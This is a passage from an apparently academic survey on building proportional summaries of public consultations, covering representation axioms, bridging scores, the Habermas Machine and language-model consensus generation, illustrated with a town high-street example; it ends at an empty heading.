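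This argument depends on the kind of statement. A Polis statement is short and usually makes one point, so a participant may agree with a dozen of them without feeling that any single one represents their view. Counting approvals makes more sense for statements like these. Fish and colleagues agree that other choices would have been reasonable. BJR seems best suited to slates where each entry is a short paragraph setting out a position.

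BJR implies JR, but Fish and colleagues prove that it neither implies nor follows from PJR, EJR or the core. One of their examples has eight participants and a slate of four statements, so each statement must represent two people. Participants 1 to 4 all approve α, but only participant 1 approves α′. Participants 5 to 8 all approve β, but only participant 5 approves β′. The slate {α, α′, β, β′} is in the core, and every participant approves at least one statement on it. But α can represent only two people and α′ has only one supporter, so one of the first four is assigned a statement they don't approve. The same happens to one of the last four. If those two both approve some statement missing from the slate, the slate violates BJR, even though each of them already approves a statement on it. Rejecting the slate for this reason is strange if the aim is only to let people find their view in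 the summary. It makes more sense if the slate should also show how common each view is, because then one statement shouldn't have to represent four people while another represents one.

Showing proportions this way can make a slate repetitive. The town's three majority statements may say nearly the same thing, and Fish and colleagues allow a slate to include the same statement more than once. Hafid and colleagues see redundancy as a drawback of BJR when the slate has to stay short. Aziz and colleagues defend giving a popular position several places on the grounds that different candidates can bring out different aspects of it. One majority statement might be about air quality and another about room for market stalls. If the majority has only one thing to say, the town could print it once with a count of its supporters and use the remaining space for other views, but that slate would violate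 BJR.

### Why BJR has a threshold

The threshold θ makes BJR weaker than it could be. A missing statement might raise the score of every member of a group, with one going from 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 1. No single threshold separates their old scores from their new ones, so the group has no valid objection under BJR. A natural change would be to drop θ and let any group object if the missing statement is an improvement for every member.

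Unfortunately, there may then be no acceptable slate at all. Fish and colleagues prove this with six participants and three places, so the quota is two. Three of the participants have these utilities:

| Participant | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The other three participants have the same pattern of preferences over three statements of their own, and neither trio cares about the other's statements. With three places for two trios, one trio gets at most one statement. Say it is α. Participant 2 then has a utility of at most 1 and participant 3 has 0. Both would do better with β, which gives them 2 and 1, and together they make up a quota. If the town prints β instead, participants 3 and 1 prefer γ, and if it prints γ, participants 1 and 2 prefer α, so whichever statement the town prints, a quota of participants prefers another.

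BJR breaks this cycle. If participant 2 is matched to α, they get a utility of 1. The missing β would give participant 3 a utility of only 1, so the pair's threshold can be at most 1, which participant 2 already has. Boehmer and colleagues add that deciding whether any slate can satisfy a version without the threshold for a given set of participants is NP-hard, so finding out could take far too long. BJR excludes some reasonable complaints, but every consultation can meet it, and there are algorithms that do so even when the candidates include statements that nobody has written yet.

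### Counting words instead of statements

BJR treats a six-word statement and a sixty-word statement the same, although the longer one takes up ten times the space. Boehmer and colleagues account for length with cost-BJR (cBJR), which limits the slate to B words in total instead of a set number of statements. A statement α of c(α) words then represents c(α) · n/B participants, rounded up or down, and a group needs at least c(α) · n/B members, rounded up, to demand it. The rest of the definition is the same as for BJR.

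Boehmer and colleagues give an example with ten people, nine of whom hold an opinion X while one holds the opposite. Within a budget of 100 words, a slate contains one ten-word statement expressing X and another expressing its opposite. This slate satisfies the version of JR for word budgets because everyone approves of one of the statements. Boehmer and colleagues call it "highly misleading" because it makes a 9-to-1 split look even. Under cost-BJR, a ten-word statement can represent only one person, so the slate leaves eight of the nine unrepresented. To satisfy cost-BJR, statements expressing X have to fill 90 of the 100 words, whether as nine short statements or one long one.

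A word budget also changes what small groups can claim. If the town allows 100 words for its 100 residents, each resident's share is one word. The six who trust the shopkeepers could claim a statement of up to six words, such as "Let the shopkeepers decide", whereas on a slate of five statements they could claim nothing. But some minority views take longer to express. The resident from the bus consultation who can't get up the hill in a wheelchair needs more than six words to explain why the stop matters.

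### Who has no claim

On the five-statement slate, 16 of the 100 residents belong to groups below the quota, and the town can leave all of them out without violating any of these axioms. A more divided town could leave out almost everyone. If the 100 residents formed ten groups of ten, no group would reach the quota of 20, and every slate would satisfy JR. Hafid and colleagues also note that a slate can satisfy both JR and BJR while omitting a very novel opinion, if that opinion is unpopular enough.

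Who falls below the quota depends on how many statements the town decides to print:

| Places (k) | Quota | Majority (62) | Keep open (22) | Weekends (10) | Shopkeepers (6) | Free places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 | 5.9 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The table shows the fewest statements each group can get under BJR. If the slate is cut from five statements to four, the people who want to keep the street open lose their only guaranteed statement. An official who would rather not hear from them could quietly make that cut on the grounds that four statements fit the page better. It is safer to fix k before anyone has counted the groups. Alternatively, where several lengths are acceptable, Fish and colleagues suggest producing a slate of each length and keeping the one that best fits participants'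 views.

The formula for the quota matters too. All the figures above use the Hare quota, n/k. The Droop quota is roughly n/(k + 1), and Aziz and colleagues say their proofs also work with the smallest whole number above n/(k + 1). With four places that number is 21, so the group of 22 would keep its claim.

The quota also rises with the number of participants. If 30 more people write in to support the ban, n becomes 130 and the quota for five places becomes 26. The group of 22 then loses its claim to a place, though none of its members has changed their mind. Proportionality should work this way if the 30 are real residents, but if they are duplicates or fakes, the minority has lost its claim only because the data wasn't cleaned.

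### Which statements count as candidates

A group can also lose its claim because of wording. Suppose 12 of the 22 saw and approved "Keep the high street open to cars", while the other ten saw and approved "Don't ban traffic from the high street". All 22 want the same thing, but they have no approved statement in common, and neither subgroup reaches the quota of 20, so five statements about banning cars now satisfy JR. EJR+ doesn't help, because it also requires one statement that the whole group approves.

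The group regains its claim if C includes a statement that both halves accept, such as "Cars should still be able to use the high street". Somebody has to write that statement and find out or predict who would agree with it. For this reason, Fish and colleagues define BJR over all possible statements on the topic, whereas Hafid and colleagues consider only the opinions that participants wrote. The same slate can satisfy JR when the candidates are limited to participants' statements but fail when they include all possible statements. A claim that a summary "satisfies JR" therefore means little unless the set of candidates is specified.

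None of these axioms requires accurate wording. They take approvals or utilities as given, whether participants supplied them or a model guessed them. If the 22 residents approve "Some people have concerns about the high street", that statement satisfies their claim under JR without showing what they want. BJR is stricter, because a quota of people can reject the vague statement, but only if their scores show that they prefer a specific one. A statement that suits its supporters can also be unfair to others. The majority might approve "Everyone wants the cars gone except a few motorists", which would count towards their three places even though 22 residents want to keep the street open.

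## Proportional summaries compared with statements of common ground

An official who reads a proportional slate learns how opinion divides. The same official may also want to know what people agree on, or who would object most to a proposal, and a proportional slate needn't show either. Four rival standards would produce different summaries of the same replies:

- Consensus: publish one statement, the one that participants as a group rank highest under some voting rule.
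- Bridging: rank statements by their support across groups that usually disagree, not by total support.
- Egalitarian welfare: publish the statement s with the highest minᵢ uᵢ(s), where uᵢ(s) is participant i's utility. This makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible.
- Equal space: if participants hold m distinct views, give each view 1/m of the summary, however many people hold it.

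### Bridging scores on a small table of votes

Most bridging methods rely on what *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls diverse approval, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree with each other. Suppose 96 residents vote on four statements about the high street, and software sorts them into group A with 58 members and group B with 38:

| Statement | A agrees | B agrees | Total | Max-min agreement | Group-informed consensus |
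|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from the high street | 53 | 3 | 56 | 8% | 0.09 |
| Keep the high street open to cars | 5 | 35 | 40 | 9% | 0.09 |
| Close the street on Saturdays | 53 | 19 | 72 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Repair the pavements | 41 | 27 | 68 | 71% | 0.49 |

Max-min agreement is the simplest bridging score. It is the lowest rate of agreement in any group, so "Close the street on Saturdays" scores 19/38, or 50%. Polis has its own score, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines as a product over the opinion groups g:

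∏ (A_g + 1)/(V_g + 2)

A_g is the number of agreements in group g, and V_g is the number of votes. The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes a rate of 1/2. For the pavements, the score is 42/60 × 28/40 = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Saturday closure has four more supporters than pavement repairs but scores lower on both measures because group B is split over it. This is the best argument for bridging, since a large group can't win on numbers alone and its statements must also appeal to the other side. But a summary made of the two top-scoring statements would omit that residents are divided 56 to 40 over banning cars, which is probably what the council most needs to know.

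The scores also depend on how the software draws the groups. If it puts the 11 members of group B who oppose the pavement repairs into a group of their own, their rate is 1/13 and the score for the repairs drops from 0.49 to about 0.05, though nobody has changed a vote. The Computational Democracy Project intends the score to give a small, united group this power, but a minority that the software leaves inside a larger group doesn't get it.

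Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that adds context to posts, avoids fixed groups. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, give its model of person p's vote on statement s, with agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1:

vote ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

The first two terms measure how readily people in general, and this person in particular, agree with statements. The factors fₚ and fₛ place the person and the statement along the main line of disagreement, so fₛ is the statement's slant, and iₛ is its appeal regardless of side. As a rough illustration, put group A at +1 and group B at −1 and ignore the first two terms. "Ban cars" then has an appeal of about 0 and a slant of 0.83, while the pavements have an appeal of 0.42 and almost no slant. Saturday closure has an appeal of 0.41 and a slant of 0.41. Konya and colleagues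 penalised slant when they applied the model to dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They used it alongside max-min agreement because, with many demographic groups, max-min can exclude a statement that bridges the main divide when just one subgroup's predicted agreement is low, and that prediction may be wrong.

### The Habermas Machine

Bridging scores need statements to rank, whereas a language model can write a consensus statement from scratch. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the best-known system for this. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. One language model writes statements, and a smaller one predicts how participants would rank them. The process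 has seven steps:

1. Up to five participants privately write a paragraph each on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. The second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule under which near-identical candidates don't split the vote.
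5. The system repeats this to produce several statements. Participants rank them, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system writes revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. Participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule itself offers minorities little protection. The Schulze method selects any candidate statement that beats every other one head to head. If three of the five participants have the same first choice, that statement wins every comparison by at least 3 to 2. The other two participants' views then have to enter the statement through the drafting and the critiques.

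The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing site. In 75 groups, an extra participant acted as a mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, so this result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with experienced mediators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

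The critiques made more difference. In the three main cohorts, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer whatever they see last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which a version of the machine without access to the critiques wrote some of the later statements. Groups ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher.

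Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the group statements gave to minority opinions. They turned every opinion and group statement into an embedding and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They treated each group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions. For example, if four supporters are at 1 and one opponent is at 0, a statement at 0.8 gives the opponent a weight of 0.2, which equals their share of the group, while a statement at 0.7 gives them 0.3, which is more than their share.

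Minorities made up 29% of each group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the first statement appealed to the majority, the minority criticised it, and the revision moved towards the minority's view.

This is good evidence that a round of critiques helps minorities, but the measure only shows which way a statement leans. A statement like "There are fair concerns on both sides" could be placed in the middle of the line without including any of the minority's reasons. The placement is also imprecise, explaining only 41% of the variation in participants' own ratings of their positions. And in a group of five, a minority is one or two people. If 4% of a town uses wheelchairs, about 80% of randomly chosen groups of five would have no wheelchair user.

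The process changed opinions too. In one cohort, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a separate experiment where participants only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement within groups did not increase. Majorities grew more often than minorities. Across the three cohorts, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Agreement rose similarly in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. This rise may be welcome in a deliberation, but a council that wants a record of what residents originally thought should keep their first opinions as well as the final statement.

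Tessler and colleagues respond to the worry about false consensus by arguing that a group statement need not express a single view, and that participants may endorse one because it describes their differences fairly. They call this a form of "settled disagreement". For instance, everyone on the high street might accept "Most of us want the cars gone, but a large minority needs them to reach the shops." That statement makes the disagreement clear, but the machine selects for predicted approval, and a vaguer statement that leaves out the disagreement could win just as easily.

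### Fairness while the text is being written

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) objects that the Habermas Machine applies its voting rule only after a model has written the candidate statements. If none of them includes a minority's reason, voting cannot add it.

They build fairness into the writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Blair and Larson prompt a model with each participant's opinion and treat the resulting probabilities as that person's preferences. The possible statements then form a tree that branches at each token, and a participant's utility for a statement is the product of the probabilities along its branch. In their example, one participant says "Go solar", another says "Go nuclear", and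 the statement begins "We should":

| Continuation | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy, prioritizing solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Egalitarian welfare selects the diverse portfolio. The method also comes with a fairness guarantee, but only if the system picks its statement by lottery. A lottery p is in the ex-ante core if there is no group S and alternative lottery p′ with

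(|S|/n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every i in S, and a strict inequality for at least one of them.

Uᵢ(p) is participant i's expected utility. In effect, a group can object if its members would do better with a chance of dictating the outcome equal to their share of the participants. If the system always printed "go nuclear", the solar supporter would get 0.20. A half chance of dictating the statement would give them 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28, so always printing "go nuclear" is outside the core. Always printing the diverse portfolio is inside it. A lottery that maximises the product of everyone's expected utilities is always in the ex-ante core, and Blair and Larson show how to generate text token by token according to such a lottery.

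"Ex ante" means before the draw, but the public sees only the result. Suppose 80 residents give a utility of 1 to a statement for the car ban and 0 to one against it, while 20 residents do the reverse. The fair lottery selects the first statement with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. This is proportional over many consultations, but each report leaves out one side completely.

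Blair and Larson have no guarantee for a single statement. There they use search methods that try to maximise egalitarian welfare. One of these, beam search, keeps the four most promising unfinished statements at each step and extends them. To measure worst-case agreement, they calculated how surprising each finished statement was to a model prompted with each participant's opinion, and took the highest figure. This measure, perplexity, is lower when a text fits the opinion better. Averaged over three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the results were:

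| Method | Worst-case perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Search that looks four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt with prompts | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

Beam search had an advantage because it optimised the measure the researchers used to score it. The original machine's statements came from a different language model, which may account for part of their poor score. Most importantly, no participants rated these statements. In a separate test with 42 people's views on abortion, the model's probabilities correlated with people's ratings, but Blair and Larson call the correlation "still somewhat low".

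There is a good case for egalitarian welfare when one person stands to lose far more than anyone else. The majority can't outvote the wheelchair user at the Mill Road stop, for example. But no one else can be outvoted either, so if 95 residents score a specific proposal 3 and one scores it 0, it loses to a platitude that everyone scores 1. Two statements also tie if each has one opponent who scores it 0, even if one has 90 supporters and the other has two.

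### Can a slate be both proportional and bridging?

*Selecting Interlacing Committees* (Dong, Bullinger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which bridging doesn't reduce the number of statements anyone approves. Four participants choose a slate of four statements. Participants 1 and 3 approve c₁ and c₃, and participants 2 and 4 approve c₂ and c₄. Participants 1 and 2 also approve b₁, and participants 3 and 4 also approve b₂. On the slate {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄}, everyone approves two statements, but the participants fall into two camps with no approved statements in common. On {c₁, c₂, b₁, b₂}, everyone still approves two statements, but shares each one with a different person. Both slates are equally good under the usual proportional voting rules, so a summariser could use bridging to break the tie.

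Proportionality and bridging sometimes conflict. Dong and colleagues score a slate by how many pairs of participants approve a common statement on it. They prove that if a voting rule always achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible score, and always satisfies extended justified representation (EJR) to a degree β, then α + β ≤ 1. A degree of β = 1/2 means that a group must be twice the usual size before it can claim its statements. A summariser can get close to this limit by giving half the places on the slate to bridging and half to proportionality.

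That limit describes the worst case. *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (Neoh, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) examined 338 real votes in which residents chose local projects to fund. In 72% of them, some outcome both linked as many pairs of voters as possible and gave as many voters as possible at least one project they approved. An outcome with the most linked pairs also passed a rough test for EJR in only about 39% of the votes, though the true share may be higher because the test can report violations that aren't real. Projects with different costs differ from statements in a summary, but the results suggest that a summariser should check for a conflict rather than assume one.

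Counting linked pairs has the same weakness as consensus. Neoh and colleagues point out that if every voter approves the same project, any outcome that includes it gets a perfect score, whatever else it contains. A slate would likewise get a perfect score if it included a single platitude that everyone agrees with, such as "The high street matters to our town."

### Matching the standard to the purpose

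Consensus suits a group that has to sign one text, such as a joint letter or a negotiated agreement. Bridging is useful earlier in that process, when a mediator wants to find proposals that both sides could accept. Egalitarian welfare makes most sense for small groups that anyone can leave. None of these is a good way to tell a council how residents divide over a car ban. Lazar and Manuali also argue that where people disagree deeply, language models shouldn't replace the fair and transparent procedures that settle the matter. A council with a persuasive consensus statement would still need to vote.

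Giving each view equal space works when the goal is to find reasons or risks, as in an engineer's review of a bus route. It fails as a picture of public opinion because it hides how common each view is. It also rewards people for splitting one view into several. For example, motorists could double their space by presenting access for shoppers and access for deliveries as two views.

Proportionality is the best of these standards for showing a decision-maker how opinion divides, but it can make people look more divided than they are. A slate of two statements about the high street might be "Ban cars" and "Keep the high street open to cars". Both are accurate, and every resident approves one of them, but the council wouldn't learn that 68 of the 96 want the pavements repaired.

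A slate of three statements can include both sides of the car dispute and the demand for pavement repairs. Suppose residents score the statement for their side of the dispute 3, any other statement they agree with 2, and the rest 0. The quota is 32 residents. The slate "Ban cars", "Keep the high street open to cars" and "Repair the pavements" satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR). The first two statements represent 32 residents each, and the third represents the remaining 24 supporters and eight opponents of the ban, all of whom can be residents who want the repairs. If the town replaced "Keep the high street open to cars" with Saturday closure to make the slate more harmonious, all 40 opponents of the ban could object.

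Some reports, such as those from Polis, already combine the two approaches. In their project on rules for AI assistants, Konya and colleagues paired each common-ground policy with a "citizens' statement" of the most widely shared reasons for and against it. A combined report needs to label which statements are shared and which belong to one side, because a reader could otherwise mistake "Repair the pavements" for a third position in the argument about cars.

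## Selecting statements participants wrote themselves

The most direct way to build a slate is to choose from the sentences participants wrote. Polis does this when it lists the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a list can leave out 49% of participants if the other 51% agree with a different set of comments. Polis also reports the statements that distinguish each opinion group, which helps but doesn't formally guarantee representation.

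### Three rules on one table of votes

Suppose 12 residents say what the town library needs, and the summary has room for four statements. The quota is 12/4 = 3.

| Statement | Approved by residents | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Open on Sundays | 1–7 | 7 |
| Open later on weekdays | 1–6 | 6 |
| Open earlier on Saturdays | 1–5 | 5 |
| Open on bank holidays | 1–4 | 4 |
| Put in a lift | 8–10 | 3 |
| Buy more books in Polish | 11 | 1 |
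| Lend out tools | 12 | 1 |

The four most popular statements are all about opening hours. Choosing them leaves residents 8 to 12 without a statement that represents them, although the three who want a lift make up a full quota.

The greedy rule for justified representation (JR) first picks Sunday opening, which has seven supporters. It then counts only people who have no statement yet and picks the lift, which three of them support. That leaves only residents 11 and 12, who are too few to claim a place, so the slate satisfies JR whatever fills the last two places. If the rule keeps going, it adds Polish books and tool lending. Everyone then has a statement, but the seven residents who want longer hours share one, while the other five have three.

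The Method of Equal Shares, which Peters and Skowron introduced in 2020, does more for large groups. Give each resident one token and let each statement cost a quota of tokens, which is three here. In each round, the supporters of a statement split its cost as equally as they can, and the rule buys the statement with the lowest price per person:

1. Sunday opening costs its seven supporters 3/7 of a token each, or about 0.43. They keep 0.57.
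2. Later weekdays cost six people 0.50 each, which leaves them 0.07. (The five who want earlier Saturdays had only 2.86 tokens between them, so they couldn't afford it.)
3. The lift costs its three supporters a whole token each.
4. No group can afford another statement, so one place stays open.

*Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2023) describes a way to fill the open slot. Everyone receives more tokens at the same rate until some group can pay for its statement. The supporters of earlier Saturdays can pay first, because they need about 0.53 more tokens each, while the resident who wants Polish books needs two more.

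According to *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025), the method satisfies extended justified representation (EJR). The slate with Polish books and tool lending doesn't satisfy EJR, because residents 1 to 6 make up two quotas and agree on two statements, but none of them approves more than one statement on the slate. The three statements bought with the original tokens are already enough to satisfy EJR here, so a town that cares about small minorities could give the open place to Polish books instead of a third statement about opening hours.

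*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) calls these two aims proportionality and diversity, where diversity means that as many people as possible approve of at least one statement on the slate. The slate that covers all 12 residents is the most diverse, but it is unfair to the largest group.

### When most of the votes are missing

These rules assume that every participant votes on every comment. In the Taiwanese government's Polis conversation about ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 11 of them. Votes this sparse can show how popular each comment is, but they give much less information about whether two comments have the same supporters.

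Halpern and colleagues show how missing votes can leave a group unrepresented. Suppose half the participants approve only statement 1 and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3, so each statement has 50% support. A slate of two must include statement 1 to satisfy JR, but if nobody has voted on more than one of the three, there is no way to tell from the votes which statement is essential. Choosing two at random leaves out statement 1 a third of the time.

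They prove that methods fail for this reason if they decide in advance which statements to show people. For a slate of two, the number of participants needed to reliably satisfy JR grows at least as fast as the square of the number of statements. For some longer slates, it grows at least as fast as the eleventh power, so doubling the number of statements multiplies that minimum by about 2,000.

Methods that use earlier votes to decide what to show next can do much better. Halpern and colleagues propose one that uses proportional approval voting, which gives a slate one point for the first statement each participant approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. In the library example, the four statements about opening hours score 12.67. Replacing bank holidays with the lift takes a quarter of a point from each of four residents and gives a full point to each of three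 others, so the score rises to 14.67.

The method keeps a draft slate and shows it to new participants with some other statements. It swaps one of these into the slate when the participants' votes suggest that doing so would raise the slate's score, and it stops when no statement outside the slate would add much. The final slate satisfies extended justified representation (EJR) with high probability, and the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

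That number also grows with the sixth power of the slate's length. For 197 comments, a slate of eight, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula gives a worst-case bound of about 118 billion participants. If only groups of twice the usual size get the guarantee, the bound falls to 118 million, which is still too many for any real consultation to rely on the theorem alone.

Simulations are more encouraging. Halpern and colleagues used data from 13 Polis conversations, filled in missing votes with predictions, and simulated 87 to 1,000 participants voting on 20 comments each. A refined version of their method, which reuses earlier votes, met a sufficient condition for EJR in 83% of tests. Selecting the most popular comments failed to meet it in 38% of tests, even with every vote available, though a slate that fails the condition may still satisfy EJR. A platform can use the method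 only if it lets the algorithm determine some of the comments participants see. The platform also needs a deadline for new comments, since a minority that submits its statement late may not get enough votes on it.

Far fewer votes may be enough if the aim is only diversity. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, tested this on 18 Polis datasets, again after filling in the missing votes. They asked each participant about one set of 20 statements on average. The resulting slates of eight covered about 85–95% as many people as slates chosen with complete votes. When a tenth of the answers were also wrong, this relative coverage fell to 70–80%.

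Another option is to have a random sample of people vote on every candidate statement. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, proves that the sample needn't grow with the population and needs to grow only slowly with the number of candidate statements. But it must grow quickly with the length of the slate, so this method suits short slates and a shortlist that people can read in one sitting. No sample is large enough to reliably guarantee JR under the smaller Droop quota, which would cover some groups just below the usual quota of n/k.

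Organisers can also predict the missing votes, as Remesh does. Grossi objects that this attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. A stricter test is whether a slate would satisfy JR however the missing votes turned out, and *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) shows that a computer can check this efficiently. But when people have voted on only 5% of the comments, hardly any slate would pass, because most participants might reject everything on it.

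### The price of representation

A convener may want a slate to be popular, civil or conciliatory as well as representative. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much of such a quality is lost by requiring JR. They define the "price of JR" as the best score any slate can get on that quality, divided by the best score of a slate that satisfies JR. A price of 1 means that requiring JR does not lower the best possible score.

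In the worst case, the price of JR can reach k when the score is the lowest approval rate in any political group, and it has no limit when the score comes from software that reads only the text. But if participants fall into γ groups, with γ smaller than k, and each group has a comment that all its members approve, then γ comments are enough to satisfy JR. The other k − γ places can go to the highest-scoring comments, so the price is at most k/(k − γ). For two groups and eight places, that is 8/6, or about 1.33.

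Revel and colleagues then chose eight comments for each of ten questions about campus protests, using Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. They added comments greedily until the slate satisfied JR and filled the remaining places by score:

| Score | Slates that met JR without the rule | People with no approved comment, before and after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% → 5% | 1.05 |
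| Lowest approval in any political group | 5 of 10 | 15% → 4% | 1.06 |
| Software rating of respect, reasoning, etc. | 10 of 10 | 4% → 2% | 1.18 |

These prices are low, and the last one is overstated. The slates chosen by the software already satisfied JR, so their true price is 1. The extra 0.18 arose because the greedy method replaced high-scoring comments unnecessarily. A convener should first test whether the preferred slate satisfies JR and change it only if it doesn't.

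The greedy method never needed more than two comments to satisfy JR. This limits how much is lost by requiring JR, but Hafid and colleagues cite it as a weakness, because JR placed no requirement on the other six comments.

Balanced justified representation (BJR) applies to the whole slate, but it allows statements whose supporters overlap. Suppose a slate has two places, residents 1 and 2 approve statement A, residents 2 and 3 approve B, and only resident 3 approves C. Both {A, B} and {A, C} satisfy BJR. Hafid and colleagues propose a rule, DiverseBJR, that picks {A, C} because A and C have no supporters in common. It is debatable whether this is an improvement, because it replaces a statement two people support with one that only one person supports, and resident 2's support for both A and B is the kind of link a bridging slate is meant to preserve.

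Their comparison, from February 2026, covered six questions about protests from the same Remesh data collection, with 105 to 307 participants each. They compared DiverseBJR with greedy versions of JR and BJR, total approvals, bridging across political groups, a rule that spreads the slate across the range of opinions, and random choice. The measures were:

- the share of participants with no approved statement, overall and in the median political group
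- the highest level of agreement across political groups for any statement on the slate
- how far the least-covered opinion was from the slate
- how many statements on the slate were redundant.

No rule was best on every measure. On the two controversial questions, JR, BJR and DiverseBJR left the fewest people unrepresented when the slate was very short, and DiverseBJR was usually best with two or three statements. On longer slates, the rule that spreads out opinions sometimes did better than JR and BJR. Choosing by total approvals did about as well as choosing at random, or worse, and bridging fell between total approvals and the JR family. The JR family chose statements with about as much agreement across political groups as the most popular statements had.

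The case against choosing statements by popularity looks solid, but the case for DiverseBJR in particular is weaker. The study included only two controversial questions, and it used the same data source as Revel and colleagues and, like them, relied on predicted votes. Hafid and colleagues found similar results with complete votes from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly, but those groups had only five opinions each. DiverseBJR also treated two opinions as near-duplicates unless more than 80% of participants voted differently on them, which is a very loose definition.

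### Rules that participants can check

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that in a binding public process, people must be able to recompute why they saw one argument and not another. They set seven criteria for choosing the arguments that participants in a deliberative poll read:

- The same evidence and settings always give the same result.
- An argument's score depends only on itself and the arguments it links to.
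- It doesn't matter who the author is.
- The rule doesn't interpret the text.
- Anyone can reconstruct past selections.
- Every score breaks down into parts that people can dispute.
- Each participant controls their own settings.

Their rule scores each argument by the number of people who cited it when they voted, plus a fraction of the citations of any arguments it supports or rebuts. For example, 31 people might cite the argument that night buses reduce drink-driving, which rebuts a complaint about noise that nine people cite. If the fraction is a half, the drink-driving argument scores 31 + 0.5 × 9 = 35.5. Each side of the question gets the same number of places.

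This protects the smaller side of a yes-or-no question but does little for rare reasons within a side. In the same example, the rule shows two arguments for night buses and leaves out the one about emissions, which only three people cite. Syed and colleagues suggest that pollsters could publish extra weights for reasons that a minority holds, though their rule includes none by default.

They tested the rule in about 17,000 runs with simulated participants. With 20 arguments per side, the rule showed people 80.6% of the reasons on average, compared with 83.7% for a method that could read what each argument was about. Not reading the text therefore reduced coverage only slightly, but random selection did about as well as the rule. The rule did clearly better than random selection (58% compared with 51%) when 70% of newly written submissions gave no valid reason for their side. It did worse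 (37% compared with 44%) when a quarter of participants flooded the poll with near-identical arguments. Much of the rule's advantage depends on how well participants ignore bad arguments, and real people may be better or worse at this than the simulated ones.

### Is it worth keeping participants' own words?

The main benefit is that people can trace why a statement was selected. With the table of votes, any resident could redo the library calculation on paper and find out why the lift got a place. Grossi argues that nobody can do this in practice with a large language model, which may undermine the legitimacy of important decisions that rely on one. Quoting people directly also avoids softening or reversing what they wrote, although quotes can mislead out of context. People might plausibly trust such a summary more, but participants in these tests weren't asked whether they did.

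Keeping people's own words can also cause problems. Someone might write, "Put in a lift and stop wasting money on the mayor's car." Residents who want the lift but like the mayor may vote against the statement, and an editor who removes the second half after the vote publishes a sentence that nobody voted on.

Quotes can also identify people. If a wheelchair user writes that they can't get up the hill from Mill Road, neighbours might recognise them even if the quote is anonymous. Deleting the mention of the wheelchair would protect the writer's privacy but remove the reason for their objection. This problem is worst for small minorities, because fewer people could have written the sentence.

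The most serious limitation is that extraction can't combine two wordings of the same demand. A group split between two wordings, like the 22 residents who wanted to keep the high street open, can only regain its claim through a newly written statement. If there is no time to hold another vote, the town has to predict who would approve that statement.

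## Generating new statements with a proportionality guarantee

A language model can write the statement missing for the 22 high-street residents and predict how many of them would accept it. However, it is very hard to prove anything about what a model will write. Fish and colleagues address this with a two-step approach they call generative social choice. They first assume that a model answers two kinds of question perfectly, and prove that an algorithm using those answers always satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR), which matches each statement to an equal share of participants. They then test how close a real model comes to perfect answers.

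### The two queries

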